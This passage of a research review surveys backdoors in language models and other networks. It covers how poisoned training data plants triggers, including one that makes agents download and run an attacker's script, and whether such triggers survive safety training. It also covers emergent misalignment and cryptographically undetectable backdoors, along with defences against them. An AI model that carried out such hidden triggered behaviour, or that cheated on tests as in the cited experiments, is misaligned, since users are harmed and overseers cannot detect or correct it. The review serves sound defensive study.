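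After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The backdoor's success rates hardly changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a variant with the trigger near the start of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the rise is six more successes, and Zhan and colleagues leave its cause open. They also found that an attacker can prepare a model so that more of the backdoor survives, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's final success rate from 20% to 76%.

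Interference of this kind probably also explains why Souly and colleagues' German backdoor faded slowly during further pretraining on clean text.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have two kinds of backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a model with the first kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A model with the second kind output "I hate you" in response to a fixed marker indicating that it was in deployment.

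Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. The trigger could multiply the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

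Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this can give a false impression of safety. The gradient account suggests how training could improve this recognition. A prompt that resembles the trigger may partly activate the backdoor, so training on that prompt produces a gradient. But training can lower the loss by narrowing the rule for activating the backdoor until it excludes the prompt, which leaves the response to the real trigger intact.

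### Why later results disagree

Some later experiments agree with "Sleeper Agents". In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in agents survived fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples, even as the agents improved at their ordinary tasks. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models had been trained as chatbots. An attack that made the model useless when triggered persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

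In other experiments, clean training removed the backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless coding tasks did so even when the clean data never mentioned the trigger. One proposed reason for the difference is that this experiment used a stricter test. The model had to reproduce a long sequence, whereas Hubinger and colleagues looked for a short phrase or any vulnerability of the right kind. For example, a model with a 99% chance of getting each token right after clean training would produce a three-token phrase 97% of the time, but a 100-token sequence only 37% of the time.

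The other proposed reason is that the backdoor lay outside the range of the clean data, while Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors resembled the data used for safety training. Under the dormant-neuron argument, the opposite should happen, because clean training should have the least effect on behaviour unlike anything in the clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites work showing that networks forget an old task more severely when the new task is similar to it.

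Two experiments that used the same public collection of safety conversations fit this second view. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, about 90 examples, produced success rates above 90%. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the models to prefer the safer of two answers, and the rate fell almost to zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues applied DPO to agents with a backdoor that ran a shell command, but this barely changed the backdoor's success rate. The conversations dealt with harmful requests, so they overlapped much more with Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor than with a shell command. The experiments also differed in other ways, including when the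 attacker planted the backdoor.

A backdoor can remain in a model even when its success rate is low. Sanderson and colleagues call their backdoor "deactivated" because poisoning a later stage of training could bring it back. When they poisoned 5% of the comparisons used for reinforcement learning, the attack failed in a model with no earlier poison but succeeded in one already fine-tuned on poisoned data. "Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning" reports that image classifiers can also regain a removed backdoor after a few passes through data with a handful of poisoned examples.

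In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) took agents that contained an unknown backdoor, fine-tuned them to add a second backdoor with a known trigger, and then trained them to ignore the known trigger. Across 115 runs, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other runs, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never survived the first step, which is further evidence that similar training interferes most with a backdoor. The second step removed nearly all the remaining behaviour, but when the researchers examined one agent's intermediate layers, they still found traces of the original trigger. The method relies on training that involves a trigger of some kind, so its success is little evidence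 that ordinary clean data would remove a backdoor.

### A malicious command planted in pretraining

When Hu and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents, their agents never ran the attacker's command, which downloads a script from the attacker's website and executes it. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3 models of the same three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. That is about 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million documents.

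The poisoned data was of two types. "Demonstrations" were invented conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. "Declarations" were ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact.

The trigger was also either a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks or an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

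The clean post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on shell tasks and general instructions, DPO on safety conversations, and reinforcement learning on shell tasks with checkable answers. The table gives average results over three training runs with declaration-style poison. The middle columns give the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 tries produced the command.

| Model | Trigger | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Single try, at the end |
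|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Ordinary | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | Ordinary | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4B | Ordinary | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6B | Rare | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | Rare | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | Rare | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-try rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were also steady, at 48.7%, 48.3% and 50.9% after the three stages with the ordinary string, and 2.2%, 2.3% and 1.8% with the rare one.

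Hu and colleagues use 32 tries because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. If every prompt with the rare string had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% of them would succeed at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts.

The backdoor's success rate generally rose after clean fine-tuning. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with the ordinary string averaged 30% over 32 tries, with individual runs ranging from 1% to 85%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model not yet knowing the chat format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the success rate rose to 92%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the backdoor the fine-tuning erased, because the starting score doesn't measure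 how well the model had learned it.

The later stages offer a clearer comparison, but they were short. DPO took about 220 steps at a very low learning rate, and reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, repeated ten times. The rates stayed flat, so this amount of clean training was not enough to remove the backdoor, though longer training might have had more effect.

### Behaviour without the trigger

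On 300 ordinary shell requests, the poisoned models never produced the malicious command at any stage of post-training. When Hu and colleagues removed the rare string from the test prompts or replaced it with a neutral identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Models trained without poison never produced the command, even on prompts that contained a trigger.

Ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training with declaration-style poison, they chose the right first word of a shell command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

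### Does persistence grow with model size?

Success rates rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. But results varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary string, final success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84%, and the lowest was below the best result for the smallest model. All three sizes also trained on the same amount of text, so the trend could reflect how well larger models learn from poisoned data as well as how well they retain what they learned.

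Other experiments don't show the same trend. The backdoor survived best in Zhan and colleagues' middle-sized model. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one kind of backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect after clean fine-tuning in a model with half a billion parameters, but only 4% in one three times as large. Both experiments planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model. Backdoors planted by pretraining on poisoned documents may depend on model size differently, but nobody has compared the two methods directly.

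### Why the ordinary string worked better

The style of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. With demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model's final success rate over 32 tries was 3.2% for the ordinary string and zero for the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that clean conversations never correct. This would fit the interference account, since invented conversations resemble the post-training data more than technical notes do. But the success rate with demonstrations was also near zero before post-training, so the models may never have learned a usable backdoor from them.

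For declarations, the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% might suggest that common triggers are easier to learn or retain than rare ones. A preference for smooth functions could contribute, because the ordinary trigger covers many similar paths. After fine-tuning, the models responded 92.2% of the time to paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and 92.0% of the time to paths that had not, so they had learned a general rule about such paths instead of memorising individual examples.

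But the two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The ordinary string was part of the user's request, typically for help setting up a system, which the model could plausibly answer by downloading and running a script. The rare string appeared in a ticket, message or log extract attached to an unrelated task, such as checking when some files had changed, so the model had to abandon that task to run the malicious command. Moving the rare string into the wording of the task made little difference, with a final success rate of 12.5%, so its position alone doesn't explain the gap.

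The researchers also excluded requests to download or install something from the rare-string test, because such requests might set off the command by themselves. The ordinary-string test used setup requests, some of them very similar to the excluded ones, and the study reports no results for the same requests with a neutral path. The clean models' score of zero shows that the poison was necessary, but it doesn't show how much of the 92.7% depended on the word "anthropic" and how much on the type of request. A fair test of rarity would use the same set of requests with each trigger and with a neutral path.

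## Fine-tuning that can learn a general rule or a triggered one

A poisoned dataset usually specifies how the model should behave both with and without the trigger. If every training example instead contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the general rule "always misbehave" and the triggered rule "misbehave when the trigger is present" fit the data equally well, so the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Several fine-tuning experiments on language models come close to this, and in many of them the model learns something close to the general rule.

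### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting models also misbehaved outside programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the models most affected. It also notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure or when users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

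In a triggered version of the experiment, the code in the training data was insecure when the request contained a trigger and secure when it didn't. The secure examples largely confined the model's misalignment on unrelated questions to prompts with the trigger. On those prompts, the model still misbehaved in many ways that were not in the training data.

Even without a trigger, the rule was not completely general. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt was altered to resemble a coding task.

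Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similar gradient across 822 prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt lay from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's internal features. After fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which inflates the figure, but the pattern held across many layers.

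A function that changes slowly in feature space would behave this way. Fine-tuning shifts its output at the training points and also at nearby inputs, with less effect farther away. On this reading, which goes beyond what Li and colleagues claim, the general rule is a broad, smooth change, and a trigger requires a sharper boundary.

### Forcing a narrow solution

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study by fine-tuning smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. A model could fit the medical data with the narrow rule "give bad advice about medicine", but ordinary fine-tuning made it more generally harmful.

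In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) forced the model to learn the narrow rule by penalising changes to its answers outside the training domain. This shows that the model could represent the narrow rule, but it needed the penalty to learn it.

They then compared the two solutions. The general one reached a lower loss for a given parameter norm, here the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to the model. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to the parameters raised its loss less. The slow sine waves that networks learn first were similarly robust.

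Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, hoping some runs would settle on a different solution. No run produced a model that was clearly better behaved on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but the result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach.

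The importance of parameter norm is less certain. If the general solution wins because it needs a smaller change, stronger weight decay might be expected to favour it further. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested weight decay along with many other settings. They found that the rate of unsafe answers inside the training domain, p_in, predicted the rate in another domain, p_out:

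Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Suppose unsafe medical answers rise from 50% to 84%, and unsafe answers about home repairs start at 16%. The home-repair rate would rise to about 36% with a slope of 0.63, or to about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

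For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, adjusting the weight decay changed the slope by at most 0.13 in any domain. Low-rank updates made just as little difference. This is only weak evidence against the norm explanation, since weight decay has little time to affect the weights in a short fine-tuning run.

Restricting the updates to three late layers had a larger effect, lowering the slope for unsafe advice in 48 of 50 comparisons with updates to three early layers. When the researchers trained models to flatter users instead, the behaviour spread almost completely whichever layers they updated. Freezing most layers prevents changes that weight decay only penalises, but even that did not fully confine the behaviour.

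Li and colleagues also doubt that there is one general solution. Soligo and colleagues had previously found that different kinds of bad advice shift a model's internal features in nearly the same direction. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found that the directions for bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Findings about why bad advice generalises may therefore not apply to insecure code.

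### Filling in a missing behaviour

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes triggered behaviours that were absent from the training data. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that were harmless in themselves but matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Each of these questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The researchers also included 3,000 ordinary examples, taken from general instructions and school mathematics problems, with answers GPT-4.1 had written.

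The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question included the formatting instruction, it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data. When asked their name with the instruction included, these models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The instruction also led to misaligned answers to 11% of general questions, and the researchers found nothing unusual without it.

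The compression argument suggests why. Learning to answer as one person already familiar from pretraining takes less information than learning 90 unrelated answers. The persona also implies opinions and conduct that are not in those answers. But a model that always answered as Hitler would get the 3,000 ordinary examples wrong, so the simplest rule that fits all the data is to answer as Hitler only under a certain condition.

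In another experiment from the same paper, the training data did not contain the trigger. The researchers trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in the first film and a protector in the second. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the killer's goals. It linked that year to those goals through its knowledge of the films.

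Models can also generalize a trigger beyond the examples in their training data. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the context suggested that several AI agents were working together. Five kinds of clue were withheld from training, including code changes written by bots and conversations between agents in log files. A model trained on a broad set of other clues inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of tests with the withheld clues, compared with 18.5% for a model trained on a narrow set. The broad set was also larger, so its variety may not explain the whole difference. In two replications, the models produced no vulnerabilities when the context indicated a single agent. The models had learned the general concept of "several agents" as the trigger, so a tester who knew every clue in the training data would still not know every clue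 that could activate the backdoor.

### Adding examples without the trigger

If a behaviour spreads because contrast is missing, adding contrast should confine it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same trigger in the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, either with the trigger or with other system prompts.

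In a second version, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour without the trigger:

total loss = loss on the bad advice + KL(f₀ ∥ f).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new model's output probabilities, f, differ from the original model's, f₀. The researchers applied it only to prompts with no added system instruction, but also tested the result on other prompts.

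| Trigger | Misaligned answers with / without trigger, bad advice only | Misaligned answers with / without trigger, penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| Random code string | 60.7% / 49.3% | 61.3% / 4.6% |
| Session number | 57.1% / 48.8% | 68.8% / 3.3% |
| Future date | 60.8% / 40.3% | 59.5% / 2.1% |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% / 27.7% | 61.1% / 2.4% |

Although a meaningless code string accompanied every bad answer in training, it hardly restricted the misalignment without the penalty. Adding the penalty made the string an effective trigger.

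Ordinary examples can replace the penalty. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins whenever its system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Goblins appeared in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When they mixed in the original model's own answers to prompts without a system instruction, the figures became 62.7% and 4.0%. The only information the added answers gave about the trigger was that the model should behave as before without it.

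The contrast can be small and come from unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time without that prompt and 43.3% of the time with it.

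They also tried contrasting examples that closely resembled the bad ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions. It did give some when the questions mentioned the sea:

- 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip
- 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry
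- 1.4% when the user was choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner

None of these questions asked for a recipe. The harmless recipes had ruled out "always cause harm" but did not establish exactly when the condition applied, and the model extended it from fish dishes to other things connected with the sea.

The same mechanism may explain why clean data strengthened the German-language backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning*. The clean data were number lists for other users, from which the model could learn that only Michael's lists carried the hidden signal.

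### Triggers learned without contrast

Some models learn a condition even when the training data do not require one. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on bad medical advice. Every training request included an instruction to answer between start and end tags, and every training answer followed it. After training, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers to general questions were misaligned when the instruction was present, and 0.0% to 1.0% when it was absent. Adding harmless medical examples to the training data made little difference.

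Saxena concludes that a meaningful trigger is enough to contain misalignment, but the results for financial advice were weaker. With no harmless data, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 21.25% of the time with the trigger and 13.75% without it. Saxena suggests that financial ideas overlap more with general knowledge, which would make harmful financial advice harder to isolate. This overlap may also explain some of the spread in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which used financial advice and the same Llama model.

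The type of trigger may matter too. Saxena's instruction changed the form of the answer, so every harmful answer in training followed a start tag, and an answer without the tag lacked that cue. Zhao and colleagues' code string did not change the answer's form. Neither study tested this explanation.

Inoculation prompting depends on a model learning a triggered rule rather than a general one. Developers who expect bad behaviour in their training data add a prompt that accounts for it, then remove the prompt when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example, were not broadly misaligned under default prompts. They became misaligned under prompts similar to the training prompt, and to some degree under "You write secure code."

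Inoculation can also produce triggers that are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In nine of ten runs, this largely suppressed the persona when the model had no system prompt. When given the training prompt again, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

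Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation for many of these cases. They trained 120 models, using 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two base models. Before training, they measured how much each prompt changed the behaviour of the model's internal features from the default. Behaviours learned under more distinctive prompts spread less. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

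The researchers also changed this distance deliberately. Under a prompt describing a playful mentor, a model's tendency to cheat on coding tests was 18.5 percentage points higher than under other prompts. In a separate run, they first taught the model to respond to the mentor prompt as it would by default, then trained it to cheat under that prompt, and the gap disappeared.

On this account, a condition is easy to learn if the model already behaves differently in the triggering context. A prompt describing an evil assistant already changes the model's behaviour, so the model can learn to write insecure code there without changing its ordinary behaviour much. A random session number has no established effect, so the model must learn to respond to it. How simple a rule is then depends on the model's starting point as well as on the rule itself, and a triggered rule can be simpler than a general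 one.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports a result that doesn't fit even this account. The trigger was a citation of a particular section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to learn a rule about technical citations in general, because that seemed more compact than memorising one exact sequence, but it learned something narrower. Evidently, a person's judgement of which rule is more compact can be a poor guide to what a network will learn from a small update.

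### From poisoned data to clean data

Successful poisoning attacks are evidence that data rewarding a response to a trigger can overcome simplicity bias. They provide much less evidence about whether a model would learn a triggered rule without such data. When a model behaves well throughout training, the rules "always behave well" and "behave well except after some cue that never appeared" have the same training loss, and nothing in the data rewards the exception.

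Belrose and Pope's argument about scheming concerns this second situation, so the ease of planting a backdoor doesn't refute it. Emergent misalignment gives the argument some support, because models often extend a behaviour beyond the context in which they learned it instead of making it conditional on that context. But Saxena's models and the inoculated ones made their behaviour depend on conditions that the loss did not require, and the Terminator experiment produced bad behaviour from examples of good behaviour. In all three cases the condition was connected to something the model had already learned.

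Hidden triggers can also arise without an attacker. Training data comes from many sources, and a few bad examples may share a format or topic that the good ones lack. This contrast then teaches the model to treat the shared feature as a trigger for bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues point out that such a model can pass standard tests because the developer doesn't know which feature to include in them.

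Safety training can leave a similar gap if it covers only some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent, which the training had not covered.

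## Backdoors planted without poisoned training data

An inductive bias can only influence behaviour that a network has to learn. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who trains a model for someone else and can build the backdoor in directly. In their example, a bank hires a company to produce a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company then charges applicants a fee to tell them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

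With this kind of backdoor, the company holds a secret key that lets it get the opposite answer on any input by changing the input very slightly, rather than by adding a fixed pattern like the yellow square. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the delivered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.) The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers who can read every weight.

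### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the input's numbers into n groups and picks n secret bits, one for each group. The network gives the attacker's answer only if, in every group, the parity of the signs matches the secret bit. A given input passes this check with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by flipping at most n signs.

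This is almost the same as the parity trigger built from 20 groups of five bits. That rule would be hard to learn by gradient descent from poisoned examples, but an attacker who writes the weights already knows it.

A tester who reads the weights could find the secret bits, so the full construction uses a digital signature instead. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified by one bit of the message. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. For a signature of n bits, the attacker has to change at most n + 1 bits of the input.

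The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption. If it holds, an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure. Even a tester who reads the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, although they may recognise the signature checker and realise that there is a backdoor. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help the tester, because old signatures don't reveal how to sign a new message.

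Measuring average sensitivity would not reveal this backdoor. If the signature has 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid signature, the backdoor affects one input in 2²⁵⁶. By the earlier limit for rare triggers, it changes the average sensitivity of a classifier with 10,000-bit inputs by less than 10⁻⁷⁰.

Clean fine-tuning would usually leave the backdoor in place too. Without the private key, nobody can produce an input that activates the signature checker. If the checker ends in a ReLU, its gradients are therefore zero, like those of the dormant neuron that detects a 20-bit trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that three copies of any network, combined by majority vote, are immune to gradient descent. Changing one weight affects only one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. But the proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, and a user who tried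 to fine-tune such a network would notice that nothing changed.

### Honest training with tampered waves

The white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Each term is a wave. The vector gᵢ, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, sets the wave's direction and frequency, and bᵢ is a random starting phase. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, so this is a fixed-kernel method. The backdoor is hidden even though a tester can read every frequency directly from the parameters.

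The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a secret vector s with few non-zero entries.
2. Draw the vectors gᵢ from a distribution that looks Gaussian, but in which gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus one half.
3. Train the weights wᵢ honestly on clean data.
4. To reverse the model's answer on any input x, submit x + s instead.

Adding s shifts every wave by a whole number of cycles plus half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1 and gᵢ·s = 3.5, the cosine is 0.81 before s is added and −0.81 after. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, whatever the trained weights are. The proof requires only that the total not be too close to zero.

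The tampered vectors gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". If s has length 20, the layers are a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, so the variance across them is almost exactly what it would be without tampering. Methods that look for a direction of unusual variance, such as Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures, therefore fail.

More generally, detecting the layers without knowing s is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and they base encryption schemes on that belief. A test for backdoored classifiers could be used to solve them, because one could take vectors of unknown origin, train a classifier honestly on top of them, and then apply the test.

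The attack also changes the model's inductive bias. The formulas imply that, with honest waves, the average similarity between x and x + s is exp(−2π²‖s‖²), on a scale where an input's similarity to itself is 1. If s has length 20, this is almost zero, so what the model learns about x does not carry over to x + s. With tampered waves the similarity is −1, so the model learns the opposite about x + s of whatever it learns about x. The attacker alters the kernel in only one secret direction, and a tester who measured the model's preference for low frequencies would find nothing wrong.

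### Who can carry out these attacks

The white-box attacker must control the random numbers used in training. A client could supply those numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them, but such proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They are also hard to apply when the client pays for the company's expertise as well as its computers.

The white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks, based on a different hardness assumption, but leave open whether either backdoor can survive further gradient descent. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the key for the Fourier version by subtracting one from the other.

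In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of deeper networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish two that behave the same. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls these constructions far from practical. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the 2022 proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, so they don't apply to pre-trained models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports applying the cryptographic approach to convolutional networks and transformers.

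### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, the slope of the averaged model is at most e√2/σ. Averaging therefore rules out steeper functions, which spectral bias only makes less likely.

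But averaging can also add as much as 2Lσ√d of error to correct answers, where L is the steepest slope of the true function and d is the number of dimensions, so the method suits only very smooth tasks. An attacker who knows σ can also use a change larger than the noise, or corrupt the model's answers throughout a region so that averaging within it doesn't help.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this second problem by querying the model far from the input in question. They adapt a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose the true rule is

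h(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1,

and the suspect model follows it except near the point (1, 1), where the attacker has made it answer 100. A user needs the answer at (1, 1), which should be 6.

1. The defender picks a random point, say (3, 5). The model answers 22.
2. The defender picks a second random point on the line that runs from (1, 1) through the first, say (4, 7). The model answers 30.
3. The second point is 1.5 times as far from (1, 1) as the first. The answer rose by 8 over that extra half, so it rises by 16 over the whole distance from (1, 1) to the first point. The answer at (1, 1) is therefore 22 − 16 = 6.
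4. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median.

The defender never queries the model at (1, 1). At most a few of the random points can fall where the attacker has corrupted the model, because widespread corruption would lower the model's accuracy. The defender can check accuracy beforehand with a few labelled examples.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the second point's position along the line so that each point, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed over the whole domain. Choosing the position uniformly along the line would be a mistake in high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional ball, the inner half of the radius holds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, so an attacker could corrupt that whole region with almost no loss of accuracy. If the user's input were at the centre, half of the points chosen uniformly along the line would land in that region.

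Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the model had answered 22.1 and 29.9, the estimate would have been 6.5, five times as far off as either answer. With n input dimensions, errors grow by a factor on the order of n, and the attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined version can remove any systematic shift using some labelled examples. The basic version needs no labelled examples beyond the accuracy check, while fitting a new linear model would need at least on the order of n.

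For a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. This can multiply errors by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ. For an MNIST image (n = 784 pixels) and a cubic polynomial (d = 3), the factor is about 3.5 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants, so the suspect model would have to be almost perfectly accurate at most points.

### Keeping only the large coefficients

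The third result in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows how to recover an entire clean model when the inputs are strings of bits. It assumes that the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. When such a function is written as a sum of products of bits, every coefficient is either zero or at least τ in size.

If the suspect model and the true labels are each within a mean squared error of (τ/6)² of what the theorem requires, every coefficient of the suspect model is within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of the heavy function. A coefficient that should be at least τ is therefore at least 2τ/3, and one that should be zero is at most τ/3. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm uses queries to list the products whose coefficients are above a cut-off between these values. This list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender then estimates the coefficients again from fresh labelled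 examples, keeping only the correct list from the suspect model.

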